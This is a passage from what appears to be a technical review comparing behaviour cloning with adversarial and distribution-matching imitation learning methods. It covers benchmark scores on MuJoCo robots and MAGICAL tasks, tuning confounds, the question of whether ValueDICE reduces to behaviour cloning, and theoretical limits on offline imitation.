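| 25 | BC | 4,698 ± 208 | 5,551 ± 1,780 | 3,272 ± 369 | 4,956 ± 21 |
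| | GAIL | 5,558 ± 81 | 11,392 ± 377 | 3,468 ± 299 | 5,056 ± 64 |

With five trajectories, GAIL scores at least five times as high as BC on every robot. GAIL's scores change by less than 4% on every robot between 5 and 25 trajectories, so it seems to have learned nearly all it was going to learn from the first five. BC needs more data, and how much more depends on the robot. On Walker2D, ten trajectories bring it most of the way to GAIL's return. On HalfCheetah, BC's return is still close to zero with ten trajectories and reaches about half of GAIL's with 25, with a very wide interval.

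A method can outperform BC by a wide margin when data is scarce without using adversarial training. The 2023 comparison also includes primal Wasserstein imitation learning (PWIL), which has no discriminator. Its learner practises for the same million steps, but a fixed formula computes the reward. The reward is higher the closer the learner's state-action pairs are to demonstrated pairs that it has not already used up in that episode. With five trajectories, PWIL scored 10,776 on HalfCheetah and between 3,168 and 3,679 on the other three robots, far ahead of BC on all four. PWIL and GAIL both practise in the simulator on a reward for staying close to the demonstrations, which probably explains most of their lead over BC when data is scarce. On Walker2D, BC scored higher than PWIL with ten trajectories (4,688 against 4,185), though the difference was within the noise, and clearly higher with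 25 (4,956 against 3,855).

### Which of the four robots count as a match

The next table extends the earlier test from Walker2D and Hopper to all four robots, again with 25 trajectories. The test requires the whole interval for the difference to fit inside 5% of GAIL's return.

| Robot | GAIL's lead | As share of GAIL's return | Range | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2D | 100 ± 68 | 2% | 1% to 3% | Match |
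| Hopper | 196 ± 475 | 6% | −8% to 19% | Undecided |
| Ant | 859 ± 223 | 15% | 11% to 19% | GAIL ahead |
| HalfCheetah | 5,842 ± 1,820 | 51% | 35% to 67% | GAIL ahead |

With ten trajectories, Walker2D is undecided, with GAIL's lead between −1% and 15%, and the other three robots are not close. The largest equal-budget comparison on these robots therefore shows one match for BC in twelve cases. Arulkumaran and Lillrank's summary that BC "remains a strong baseline when data is more plentiful" is about as strong a claim as these results support.

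The averaging may inflate some of these scores. Each score is an interquartile mean, which discards the top and bottom quarters of the results and averages the rest, taken first over the 30 test episodes of each run and then over the ten runs. A robot that fell in six of its 30 episodes would lose nothing, because all six would be among the discarded results. Compounding error should make BC fall occasionally, so it could have fallen in some Walker2D episodes despite the narrow ± 21. The averaging could hide GAIL's falls in the same way.

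### One setting for four robots

In the preprint, each method had its own best setting for each robot. In 2023, Arulkumaran and Lillrank chose one setting per method at each dataset size and used it on all four robots. They rated each setting by its lowest return on any of the four, and they note that the resulting settings are not the best for individual robots.

The effect is larger than it may seem because the search, as described, compared raw returns. No method scored above about 3,600 on Hopper, while good policies scored around 5,000 on Ant and Walker2D and over 11,000 on HalfCheetah. Once a method does reasonably well everywhere, its lowest return is almost always on Hopper, so the search in effect tunes for Hopper alone. If one BC setting scores 3,200 on Hopper and 5,500 on HalfCheetah, and another scores 3,100 and 11,000, the search picks the first.

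BC's final scores with 25 trajectories follow this pattern, with Hopper lowest at 3,272. The search would therefore have gained little by improving the setting for HalfCheetah, where BC scored 5,551. With 5 and 10 trajectories, BC scored lowest on HalfCheetah, close to zero, so the search was probably choosing among settings that all failed on that robot, however they did on the other three.

None of this shows that BC would have caught up on HalfCheetah if it had been tuned for that robot alone. GAIL also had to use one setting per dataset size across all four robots, and it did well on all of them, which is an advantage for someone who cannot tune for each task. But most people who train a robot care about only one, and with tuning for that robot, BC may score higher than the table shows.

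### What could have reversed the result

The two versions differ in at least eight ways.

| | 2021 preprint | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | PyBullet | MuJoCo |
| Demonstrator | Agent still in training ("medium") | Expert |
| Data | Every twentieth pair of a million | 5, 10 or 25 whole trajectories |
| Learning algorithm under GAIL | PPO | SAC |
| Absorbing state | No | Yes |
| GAIL's reward | AIRL's formula | One of three, chosen by the search |
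| Trials per method | 20 for each robot | 30 for each dataset size, shared by four robots |
| Final score | Mean of 5 runs | Interquartile mean of 10 runs |

Arulkumaran and Lillrank changed all of these together, so no experiment isolates the cause, but the scores give some hints. On Hopper, BC reached 93% of the demonstrations' average return in the preprint. In 2023, with 25 trajectories, it reached 94% of GAIL's return, which is close to the demonstrator's return if GAIL stopped improving because it already matched the demonstrations. BC did about equally well both times, while GAIL went from failing outright to succeeding. The explanation for Hopper must therefore lie mainly in the changes to GAIL: the absorbing state, the choice of reward, the extra restraints on the discriminator, and SAC.

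The switch from PPO to SAC could have reordered the methods by itself. GMMIL was the best method under PPO but failed under SAC. With 25 trajectories it scored −8 on Ant and 13 on Walker2D, so it had learned nothing useful on either robot. Two other methods that had worked reasonably on most of the robots in the preprint also failed. Arulkumaran and Lillrank report that all three had worked with on-policy learning in an early version of their code, and they suspect a fundamental problem in adapting these methods to learn from a buffer of old experience. A ranking of imitation methods therefore depends partly on how well each one suits the reinforcement learning algorithm it uses. BC doesn't use one, so this choice doesn't affect its score.

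The data probably mattered more on the other robots. If BC had 50,000 well-spread pairs in the preprint, it had twice as many as 25 full-length trajectories contain, and ten times as many as five. That alone could explain why BC looked strong in 2021 and very weak with five trajectories in 2023. It doesn't explain the Walker2D results, where BC scored only 20% of the demonstrations' average in the preprint but came within 2% of GAIL in 2023 with fewer pairs. A partly trained walker may be harder to copy than an expert one, or the PyBullet version of the robot may be less tolerant of errors.

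The extra trials (30 instead of 20) are an unlikely cause, because in 2023 a single setting had to work for four robots, which made the search harder.

The preprint is weak evidence that BC can match a good adversarial method, because its GAIL lacked a fix that Kostrikov and colleagues had published three years earlier. The 2023 version is a much harder test, and in it BC clearly matched adversarial performance on only one robot.

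### AIRL in a shared software library

The preprint tests AIRL separately but in a weak form, and the 2023 version treats it as part of GAIL. The software library imitation provides a better comparison for AIRL. In *imitation*, Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues (2022) introduced the library as a set of reliable implementations for other researchers to use as baselines, and ran BC, GAIL and AIRL on five robots. The fifth was Swimmer, a jointed chain that pushes itself through a fluid. The library's developers have since published a second set of scores, in imitation's *Benchmark Summary*, using newer versions of the same tasks.

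Episodes in both benchmarks have a fixed length. A Hopper that falls stays in the simulation until time runs out, so the learner cannot gain by ending an episode early or prolonging it. This removes the survival bias that complicated the earlier results. The table gives normalised scores, and those for 2022 were calculated from the published returns.

| Robot | BC, 2022 | GAIL, 2022 | AIRL, 2022 | BC, newer | GAIL, newer | AIRL, newer |
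|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Hopper | 0.86 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Swimmer | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Walker2D | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.79 |

BC's average is within 0.04 of GAIL's in both benchmarks and well above AIRL's, but the better method varies by task. In the newer benchmark, which has ten runs per cell, GAIL leads on Ant by 0.15, with a 95% interval of about 0.10 to 0.20, while BC leads on Hopper by 0.07, with an interval of about 0.03 to 0.11. Only Walker2D is a match within 0.05, since the interval for the difference runs from about −0.02 to 0.03. HalfCheetah narrowly fails this test, and GAIL's runs on Swimmer varied too much to draw a conclusion.

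These intervals come from the standard deviations on the page because the intervals that the developers print beside the averages contain some kind of error. For example, GAIL's interquartile mean is 0.957, but its stated 95% interval runs from 0.965 to 0.970.

AIRL's results are much less stable. On HalfCheetah, the standard deviation across its ten runs was 0.41, against 0.02 for BC. Its interquartile mean over all five robots was 0.92, close to BC's 0.94, but its plain mean was only 0.79, because the middle half of its runs did nearly as well as BC's and a minority did very badly. Someone who can train ten AIRL policies and keep the best may see no disadvantage, but training only one is a considerable risk, especially on Walker2D, where BC leads by 0.50, far more than noise would explain.

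AIRL's scores also changed considerably between the two benchmarks. They rose from almost random to almost perfect (0.98) on Ant and fell from 0.99 to 0.63 on HalfCheetah, while BC's scores moved by at most 0.15. In 2022, Gleave and colleagues pointed out that Fu and colleagues had reported good results for AIRL on a custom Ant, not the standard one that Gleave and colleagues used. The later 0.98 shows that AIRL can also learn a standard version. The tasks, settings and code may all have changed between the benchmarks, and any of them could be responsible for the differences in AIRL's scores.

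The benchmark page does not give the number of demonstrations. When the imitation library loads stored recordings, it uses all of them unless the user sets a lower number. Two of the matching datasets from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, *ppo-seals-HalfCheetah-v1* and *ppo-seals-Hopper-v1*, have 104 entries each. If each entry is one episode of 1,000 steps and the benchmark used them all, BC had about 104,000 pairs per robot, four times as many as in Arulkumaran and Lillrank's largest condition. BC's good scores on Ant and HalfCheetah would then be unsurprising.

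The tuning budget is similarly unclear. The tuning script in imitation tries a range of settings, picks the one with the best mean return, and reruns it with fresh random seeds, because the best of many noisy results is usually a lucky one. But the documentation does not give the number of settings tried for each method, so the benchmark cannot count as an equal-budget comparison, unlike Arulkumaran and Lillrank's.

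Picking settings by return also assumes the experimenter can measure the true reward, which a person with only recordings cannot do. Arulkumaran and Lillrank made the same assumption. However, *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning* (2021), a study of more than 10,000 trained agents, found that a substitute measure was often enough to find a workable setting.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

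Some recent papers on new adversarial methods still use BC as a baseline, and their experimental designs affect how well it can perform. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) compares methods on Ant, Hopper and Humanoid using the least expert data from which the inverse reinforcement learning baselines could still learn. That was 50 state-action pairs for Ant (a twentieth of a full episode), 100 for Humanoid and 600 for Hopper. BC trained on these pairs for a fixed 300,000 steps, and the paper mentions no early stopping. Training for that long on so little data makes a network more likely to memorise it.

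That design makes sense for a paper about learning from scarce data. But the experimenters based the dataset size on what the rival methods needed, so a poor score for BC there is weak evidence of how it would do with a few complete recordings. Arulkumaran and Lillrank's smallest condition, with up to 5,000 pairs per robot, was already unfavourable to BC.

*Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) uses 64 expert trajectories, more than twice Arulkumaran and Lillrank's maximum. Its new method, MB-AIL, learns a model of how the environment responds to actions, so it needs less interaction with the environment. The paper compares MB-AIL with BC, GAIL and a newer method, OPT-AIL, on three robots, with three random seeds. On Hopper and Walker2D, MB-AIL only performed comparably to the best of the other methods. On Humanoid, the hardest robot to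 control, it significantly outperformed all the other methods, including BC.

The Humanoid result is more informative about BC, because an adversarial method still beat it even with 64 trajectories, a fair amount of data. This agrees with the 2016 experiments, where BC did worst relative to GAIL on the same robot. MB-AIL reached its best performance on Humanoid after about 90,000 environment steps, compared with 220,000 for OPT-AIL. The advantage over BC therefore required about 90 full-length episodes of interaction, much less than the 75 million steps that GAIL took on Humanoid in 2016.

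GAIL can also do poorly on a humanoid. *LocoMuJoCo* (2026), a benchmark for whole-body control, includes an experiment comparing GAIL with motion tracking on a simulated Unitree H1, a human-sized robot. Motion tracking rewards the learner at every step for staying close to the recorded pose and, unlike BC, trains by trial and error. Over 12 recorded movements and five seeds, GAIL's median error in joint positions was about 1.8 times the tracking policy's. The experimenters attribute this to the difficulty of training a discriminator on such high-dimensional movements. But they ran both methods from the same hyperparameter file and did not tune GAIL separately, so part of the gap may be due to tuning.

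## Does adversarial training still help when the learner cannot interact with the environment?

In most of the comparisons so far, GAIL took at least a million steps in the environment during training and BC took none. Offline imitation removes that difference by giving the learner a fixed set of recordings and not letting it act in the environment until training is over. BC runs unchanged in this setting, but GAIL and AIRL do not. Their discriminators need examples of the learner's own behaviour, which come only from running the current policy, and their reinforcement learning step needs the outcomes of actions that the demonstrator never took.

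Without any interaction, the program could take states from the recordings, let the learner propose an action in each, and train the discriminator to distinguish these actions from the recorded ones. But the demonstrator visited all of these states, so the learner earns reward only for choosing the demonstrator's action in them, which is what BC already trains it to do. ValueDICE, introduced in *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching* (Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson, 2019), instead compares whole occupancy measures and can still train from recordings alone.

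### How ValueDICE avoids fresh samples

ValueDICE starts from the usual aim of adversarial imitation, which is to match the learner's occupancy measure to the demonstrator's. Write these as ρ_L and ρ_D, each scaled to add up to 1. The distance between them is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

KL(ρ_L ‖ ρ_D) = E_L[ln(ρ_L / ρ_D)]

where E_L is an average over the learner's state-action pairs. The divergence is zero if the two measures are equal, and it grows as the learner spends time where the demonstrator seldom goes. Minimising it is the same as maximising the return under the reward ln(ρ_D / ρ_L). An ideal discriminator outputs D = ρ_D / (ρ_D + ρ_L), so this reward equals ln D − ln(1 − D), the AIRL reward. Up to this point, ValueDICE and an adversarial learner with the AIRL reward have the same goal.

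The next step rewrites the divergence so that nobody has to know ρ_L or ρ_D. A standard result, the Donsker–Varadhan formula, gives

−KL(ρ_L ‖ ρ_D) = min over x of { ln E_D[exp(x(s, a))] − E_L[x(s, a)] }

where E_D averages over the demonstrator's pairs and x can be any function. The best x is ln(ρ_L / ρ_D), plus any constant. Suppose there are only two pairs, and the demonstrator divides its time between them 80:20 while the learner divides it 50:50. The best x is then ln(0.5/0.8) = −0.47 for one pair and ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.92 for the other. The term with the logarithm comes to ln(0.8 × 0.625 + 0.2 × 2.5) = ln 1 = 0, and the learner's average of x is 0.22. The KL divergence is therefore 0.22.

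Computing E_L still takes samples from the current policy. ValueDICE removes them by a change of variables, replacing x with the difference between a new function ν now and its discounted average one step later:

x(s, a) = ν(s, a) − γE[ν(s′, a′)]

Here s′ is the next state and a′ is the action that the learner's policy would choose there. If ν₀, ν₁, ν₂ and so on are the average values of ν at successive steps of the learner's episodes, the learner's average becomes

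E_L[x] = (1 − γ) × [(ν₀ − γν₁) + γ(ν₁ − γν₂) + γ²(ν₂ − γν₃) + …] = (1 − γ)ν₀

Everything after the start cancels. The policy π and the function ν then train against each other on

max over π, min over ν of { ln E_D[exp(ν(s, a) − γE[ν(s′, a′)])] − (1 − γ)E[ν(s₀, a₀)] }

The recordings supply s, a, s′ and the starting state s₀. The policy supplies only a′ and a₀, which the program can compute without moving the robot. In ValueDICE, a single network, ν, replaces both the separate discriminator and the separate reinforcement learning algorithm. Once ν is fully trained, ν(s, a) is the discounted sum of future ln(ρ_L / ρ_D), so the policy learns to choose actions with low ν.

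The practical version departs from this derivation in a few places. With γ = 0.99, step 500 of an episode would have less than 1% of the weight of step 0, so the method treats every recorded state as a possible starting state. The formula also puts a logarithm outside one average and an exponential outside another, which biases estimates from small batches of data. Kostrikov and colleagues acknowledged this bias and tried a known remedy for the part caused by the logarithm, but it made a negligible difference. *SoftDICE for Imitation Learning* (2021) lists the bias among the problems that a successor method should fix, and *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Boosting* (2024) notes that the objective can be unbiased only if the environment's transitions are deterministic. MuJoCo's simulated robots nearly satisfy that condition, so results on this standard benchmark would show little of the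 harm.

### The reported win over behaviour cloning

Kostrikov and colleagues tested ValueDICE on the MuJoCo robots with demonstrations from Ho and Ermon's experiments. In the main tests, the learner could interact with the environment. Given one trajectory, ValueDICE roughly matched or beat Discriminator-Actor-Critic on every task except Walker2D, where it was slightly worse, while behaviour cloning usually failed to reach the demonstrator's level. With ten trajectories, behaviour cloning reached that level too.

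In an offline test reported in an appendix, ValueDICE learned from a single trajectory without interacting with the environment, and it outperformed behaviour cloning. This is surprising because both methods had the same 1,000 or so recorded state-action pairs, and neither could learn anything about other states.

The BC baseline was set up with some care, using the same orthogonal regularisation as ValueDICE's policy. This penalty discourages a network from fitting its data too closely by keeping the weight vectors within a layer from pointing in similar directions. But the paper describes no search over BC's settings, and BC used the penalty strength chosen for ValueDICE.

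### Whether ValueDICE reduces to behaviour cloning

Li, Xu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Rethinking ValueDice* that offline ValueDICE is BC in another form. They point out that every state in its offline objective comes from the recordings. The objective depends on the policy only through the actions it would take in those states, so it doesn't train the policy for any others. Adversarial methods limit compounding error mainly by letting the policy practise in the off-course states it reaches, which is impossible offline.

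They prove the reduction for environments with a finite number of states and actions and γ = 0. Since every recorded state counts as a starting state, the objective becomes

ln mean[exp(ν(sₜ, aₜ))] − mean[E ν(sₜ, a)]

where both means run over the recorded steps and a is the learner's action in state sₜ. (They print sums instead of means, but with sums one could drive the expression to minus infinity just by adding a constant to ν.) Suppose the policy gives some probability to an action that the demonstrator did not take in that state. The value of ν for that pair appears only in the part after the minus sign, so the minimisation can raise it without limit and the policy's score falls to minus infinity. If the policy always copies the recorded action, both parts contain the same values of ν. The logarithm of an average of exponentials is never below the plain average, so the score cannot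 fall below 0. Copying is therefore the best policy in every recorded state, and that is also BC's solution.

Li and colleagues expect the same for γ above 0 but call the proof technically challenging. The argument above seems to carry over if the environment is finite. Raising ν for an unrecorded action still increases the subtracted term and also lowers the exponential for the preceding step, so the score again falls without limit. The argument requires only that an absorbing state close off the end of the recording, so that the score for copying stays finite.

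For γ above 0 they instead prove a related theorem about a different distance, the sum of absolute differences between the two occupancy measures at each step. Under the theorem, BC's policy is the unique best solution when there is one trajectory. The formal version requires the policy to act at random in every state outside the recording, which rules out learned recovery by assumption. The theorem also covers environments with random transitions, where it appears to be wrong. Suppose an episode has three steps and always starts in the same state. The recorded first action leads to the recorded second state only 10% of the time, while another action always leads there, and copying the recorded actions from that state always follows the rest of the recording. A policy that copies throughout matches on average 1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.2 of the three recorded state-action pairs. A policy that takes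 the other action first and then copies matches 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, so its distance from the recording is smaller. The published proof compares the first action with each later step separately and doesn't account for the later steps' combined effect.

The theorem holds when there is no randomness, because copying the expert's actions then reproduces the whole demonstration. MuJoCo has little randomness, so the mistake has little effect on the paper's explanation of its own experiments.

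A more serious limitation is that a smooth neural network, unlike a table, cannot give a single unrecorded action an enormous ν without also changing ν for neighbouring actions, so ValueDICE may converge to something other than exact copying. Li and colleagues checked this by tracking BC's loss, the squared error on the recorded actions, while ValueDICE trained on one trajectory. They concluded from the loss curves that the two methods are closely related in practice too.

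An experiment in the original ValueDICE paper is an apparent counterexample. Kostrikov and colleagues arranged a few states in a ring and recorded a demonstrator in only three of them. ValueDICE learned, in every state, to move back towards the recorded ones, which BC could not do. But the offline objective has no term for the other states, so this learner presumably drew on other experience. The full algorithm mixes in 10% old experience so that the policy can learn to return after it drifts off course.

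### Behaviour cloning with weight decay

If the two methods have the same ideal solution, ValueDICE's win in the offline test needs another explanation. Li and colleagues reran that test on MuJoCo locomotion tasks with one complete trajectory and five random seeds, and found the same gap. But in their learning curves, BC did well early in training and then got worse. This is the usual sign of overfitting, in which a network keeps improving on its training data but does worse in new situations. The risk of overfitting was high because the networks had two hidden layers of 256 units, which on Hopper means fitting about 70,000 weights to 1,000 recorded pairs.

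They added weight decay, a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights:

L(θ) = squared error on the recorded actions + λ × Σⱼ θⱼ²

A small penalty was enough. BC came level with ValueDICE and nearly reached the demonstrator's return from a single trajectory.

They also tested ValueDICE without its orthogonal regularisation, and it performed poorly. With γ set to 0, ValueDICE ignores future steps and only compares actions in recorded states, yet it could still outperform unregularised BC. Together, these results suggest that ValueDICE's advantage came mainly from regularising its network rather than from matching occupancy measures.

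The original BC baseline also had the orthogonal penalty, yet it still lost. Li and colleagues point to its network, which output both a mean action and a spread from the same hidden layers. They found that this version performed very badly. Their own network outputs only an action and is trained to minimise squared error. The cloned policies in the two papers therefore differ in their output, their loss and their penalty. The weight decay experiment isolates the effect of the penalty for the simpler network, but no experiment tests whether weight decay would have fixed the original one.

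Both papers show returns as learning curves, without a table of final scores, so readers cannot test the difference between BC and ValueDICE against a fixed margin such as 5%. Li and colleagues also do not describe how they chose λ. If they picked it by looking at returns, BC had an advantage that someone with only recordings would not have. ValueDICE's settings came from its inventors, who could also measure returns.

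The result also looks very different from Arulkumaran and Lillrank's in 2023, where tuned BC fell far short of GAIL even with five complete trajectories. The two studies used recordings from different demonstrators, and Arulkumaran and Lillrank had to use one setting for all four robots. Either difference might explain some of the gap, but a single complete trajectory is not always enough for BC, even on these robots.

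Li and colleagues attribute BC's success to the tasks. MuJoCo's transitions are almost deterministic, and its episodes start from a narrow range of states. Without randomness, a policy that starts where the recording starts and copies each action exactly will reproduce the whole recording, so no errors compound. In practice, the network copies only approximately and the starting state varies, so the robot must also tolerate small deviations.

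Later offline methods therefore have a stronger baseline to beat. *SoftDICE for Imitation Learning* claims to recover the demonstrator's policy from one trajectory with no interaction. BC with weight decay very nearly did that on similar tasks, so the result shows an advantage over BC only if the BC baseline also used weight decay or something equivalent.

### What happens with subsampled trajectories

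The explanation based on determinism requires complete trajectories, so it does not apply to subsampled data. Li and colleagues used such data to test whether ValueDICE's success came from its similarity to BC. They trained it on one in every twenty state-action pairs from ten trajectories and let it interact with the simulator. ValueDICE failed, while Discriminator-Actor-Critic still worked from the same data. With one complete trajectory, ValueDICE had performed about equally well with and without interaction.

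That pattern fits the reduction well. ValueDICE does well when the data suit BC, with no gain from interaction, and does poorly even with interaction when the data don't suit BC. An adversarial learner with a discriminator and a full reinforcement learning algorithm does make use of interaction.

Li and colleagues suspect an optimisation problem. Algorithms that estimate a state's value from their estimate for the next state can diverge, and most reduce this risk with a target network, a slowly updated copy of the value network. Discriminator-Actor-Critic has one, but ValueDICE does not. Li and colleagues report no run of ValueDICE with a target network, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

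ValueDICE can also fail on other kinds of recordings. *Deterministic and Discriminative Imitation (D2-Imitation)* (2021) introduces a competing method and compares it with ValueDICE on HalfCheetah, using demonstrations from policies trained by different reinforcement learning algorithms. ValueDICE's results depended on which algorithm had trained the demonstrator, and in some cases it did not learn the demonstrator's policy. A BC baseline with weight decay on the same recordings would have helped test whether ValueDICE is close to BC in practice, because the two should then do poorly with the same demonstrators.

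### The limit on every offline method

The experiments concern one algorithm on a few robots. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, proved something about all offline algorithms at once. Take an environment with S possible states, episodes of T steps, and a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The learner has n recorded trajectories and no other information. Ignoring constant factors, for any algorithm there is an environment in which its expected return falls short of the demonstrator's by at least

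ST²/n, or by T if that is smaller

If the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same situation, BC's shortfall is never more than this, again up to a constant. No offline method can avoid the growth with the square of the episode length in every environment, even if it trains a discriminator or learns a reward.

In the environment used for the proof, the demonstrator's action at every step earns a reward and moves the learner to a new state drawn at random. Any other action sends the learner to a dead state, where it earns nothing for the rest of the episode. One state is common, and each of the others occurs with probability 1/(n + 1), just rare enough for the recordings to miss many of them. The demonstrator's action may also depend on the time step, so seeing a state at step 3 doesn't show the learner what to do in that state at step 7.

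Suppose there are ten rare states and 99 recorded trajectories, so each rare state has a 1% chance of appearing at any step. The recordings miss a given rare state at a given step with probability 0.99⁹⁹, or 37%. The chance of meeting a rare state whose correct action is unknown is then 10 × 1% × 37% = 3.7% per step. With two possible actions, a guess is wrong half the time, so the learner has about a 1.85% chance of making a fatal mistake at each step. It loses 0.96 points on average over 10 steps and 3.5 points over 20, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss.

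Rajaraman and colleagues show that the same limit applies in this environment even if the learner can act for n episodes and ask at each state what the demonstrator would do. After one wrong action, the learner is in the dead state, where the demonstrator's answers can't help it.

The theorem rules out a universal improvement on BC, but it does not make BC the best method for any particular task. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, then argue that BC should be optimal offline on MuJoCo locomotion because those tasks resemble the worst case. A robot that takes a wrong action falls and gets no more reward. The resemblance is only partial. In the worst case, the next state is random at every step, whereas they attribute BC's success on MuJoCo to the near absence of randomness. For tasks without randomness, they cite a bound of ST/n, which grows only linearly with episode length. HalfCheetah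 also normally runs for the full episode whatever the robot does. The limit is also uninformative for very small datasets. With one trajectory of 1,000 steps, ST²/n is far larger than T, so the theorem is consistent with any offline method losing all the reward and cannot explain why BC nearly matched the demonstrator.

### What the limit leaves open

The theorem assumes that the learner has no information about how the environment responds to unrecorded actions. Rajaraman and colleagues also studied a learner that has the same recordings and is given the exact transition probabilities, as it might be with a perfect simulator. Their algorithm, MIMIC-MD, splits the recordings in half and copies the demonstrator in every state that appears in the first half. In the remaining states, where copying is impossible, it matches occupancy measures. It chooses actions so that, once an episode has left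 the recorded states, the learner visits state-action pairs about as often as the demonstrator does in the second half.

MIMIC-MD's shortfall is at most about ST^1.5/n, or T√(S/n) if that is smaller. For episodes of 1,000 steps, the first bound is lower than BC's by a factor of √1,000, or about 32. No algorithm with the same knowledge can do better than ST/n in every environment. MIMIC-MD is mainly of theoretical interest, because its optimisation problem involves polynomials whose degree equals the episode length, and solving it exactly could take too long to be practical.

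The gain is much larger on some tasks. In *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2022) analysed environments modelled on locomotion and Atari games, in which a wrong action can lead to a bad state with no way out. They prove that an adversarial method that minimises the total difference between occupancy measures has a shortfall of at most about √(S/n), and never more than about 1 point, however long the episode. The learner can use later steps to infer the correct action in a state that no recording contains, if it knows that one action leads to a dead state and that the demonstrator never went there.

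Dead states greatly help a learner that knows the environment's dynamics, but they also make Rajaraman and colleagues' worst case so hard for offline learners, which don't know the dynamics. In these results, the advantage of adversarial imitation comes from information about the environment that a learner can get by practising in a simulator but not from a file of demonstrations. Even with that information, the advantage is not universal. Xu and colleagues describe other environments, in which the learner can never leave the state it starts in, where the same method's shortfall again grows in proportion to the episode length.

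Extra recordings are another way around the limit, since the theorem counts only the demonstrator's trajectories. Many real datasets contain a few good demonstrations among a large number of mediocre ones. *Discriminator Weighted Offline Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* addresses this case with a weighted form of BC, which minimises the average of

−f(s, a) ln π(a | s)

over all the recordings, good and bad. The weight f lies between 0 and 1, and setting it to 1 everywhere gives ordinary BC. Here adversarial imitation and BC are no longer rivals: a discriminator helps to decide which recorded actions deserve copying, and supervised learning does the copying. For a fair test of such a method, the baseline would be BC tuned separately on the good demonstrations and on the whole collection, because mediocre recordings can easily make plain BC worse.

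## What happens in robotic manipulation and in tasks seen through a camera?

In nearly all the experiments so far, the learner received a short list of joint angles and speeds. A camera instead gives it thousands of pixel values, most of them irrelevant to the task. BC learns which pixels matter by predicting the demonstrator's actions. A discriminator learns from any difference between the demonstrator's images and the learner's, including differences unrelated to the task.

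Studies that compared both kinds of method on images disagree. GAIL outscored BC on average in one set of manipulation tasks, but BC outscored GAIL on most tasks in a later study. The well-known robomimic manipulation study did not include an adversarial method, so it cannot show that BC matches one.

### MAGICAL: eight tasks with ten demonstrations each

In *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation*, Toyer, Shah and colleagues (2020) introduced eight tasks in which a small simulated robot with a gripper moves around a flat workspace, usually pushing coloured blocks. In MatchRegions, it must push every block of one colour into a marked area. The researchers recorded demonstrations with a keyboard, deliberately using several strategies, and trained each method on ten recordings per task. The policy received the last four camera frames, at 96 × 96 pixels, and chose among 18 actions. GAIL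 also trained on a million steps of interaction with the simulator. Episodes had a fixed length of 40 to 320 steps, which removed the survival bias.

Scores run from 0 to 1. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over five training runs, each tested on 100 episodes. The "original" columns show results in the same setting as the recordings, and the "new colours" columns show results with randomised colours.

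| Task | BC, original | GAIL, original | BC, new colours | GAIL, new colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoveToCorner | 0.98 ± 0.04 | 0.99 ± 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| MoveToRegion | 0.89 ± 0.11 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| MatchRegions | 0.77 ± 0.09 | 0.94 ± 0.03 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| MakeLine | 0.48 ± 0.08 | 0.33 ± 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| FindDupe | 0.89 ± 0.03 | 0.98 ± 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| FixColour | 0.62 ± 0.14 | 0.99 ± 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
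| ClusterColour | 0.16 ± 0.05 | 0.12 ± 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| ClusterShape | 0.35 ± 0.11 | 0.44 ± 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.27 |

In the original setting, GAIL was clearly ahead on MatchRegions, FindDupe and FixColour. Five runs leave too much uncertainty to decide the other five tasks at a margin of 0.05. MoveToCorner comes closest to a match, with a GAIL lead of 0.01 ± 0.05.

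BC did better than GAIL when Toyer and colleagues changed the blocks' colours, although GAIL still led when they changed the blocks' shapes or positions. Part of the reason may be image augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of the images, here with small rotations, shifts, noise and colour changes. BC's policy trained on augmented images, but GAIL used them only for its discriminator because augmenting the policy's images made training unstable. However, BC still scored 0.33 on new colours without any augmentation, so augmentation explains at most about half of its lead there.

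Augmentation also determined whether GAIL or BC scored higher in the original setting. When Toyer and colleagues removed it, GAIL's average fell from 0.72 to 0.44 and BC's from 0.64 to 0.55, which put BC ahead.

The choice of camera mattered almost as much. The scores in the table come from a view that moves with the robot. With a fixed view of the whole workspace, BC and GAIL had nearly equal averages, 0.58 and 0.57, but their scores on individual tasks differed widely. GAIL led by 0.37 on MoveToRegion, and BC led by 0.24 on MakeLine.

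When Toyer and colleagues trained BC to convergence, the policy got stuck in states where the demonstrator's most likely action was to do nothing. They fixed this by deleting all the "do nothing" steps from BC's training data. They tuned BC by hand until its loss levelled off, and they list a range for only one BC setting, the number of training batches, compared with a dozen settings for GAIL. GAIL's lead may come partly from this extra tuning, since they could have tuned BC further. An average run took 32 minutes for BC and ten hours for GAIL.

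### Ten image tasks where BC usually won

In *An Empirical Investigation of Representation Learning for Imitation*, Chen, Toyer and colleagues (2021) ran both methods on ten image-based tasks. They wanted to know whether representation learning helps imitation, not to compare the two methods. Representation learning here means training the layers that process images on a side task, such as reconstructing the image or predicting the next frame, before or during imitation.

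Three tasks came from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated control problems, and four from Procgen, a set of simple video games with randomly generated levels. The other three came from MAGICAL. The appendices to *An Empirical Investigation of Representation Learning for Imitation* give 250 trajectories from a trained agent for each Control Suite task, about 110,000 frames for each Procgen game, and five human demonstrations for each MAGICAL task, half as many as in 2020.

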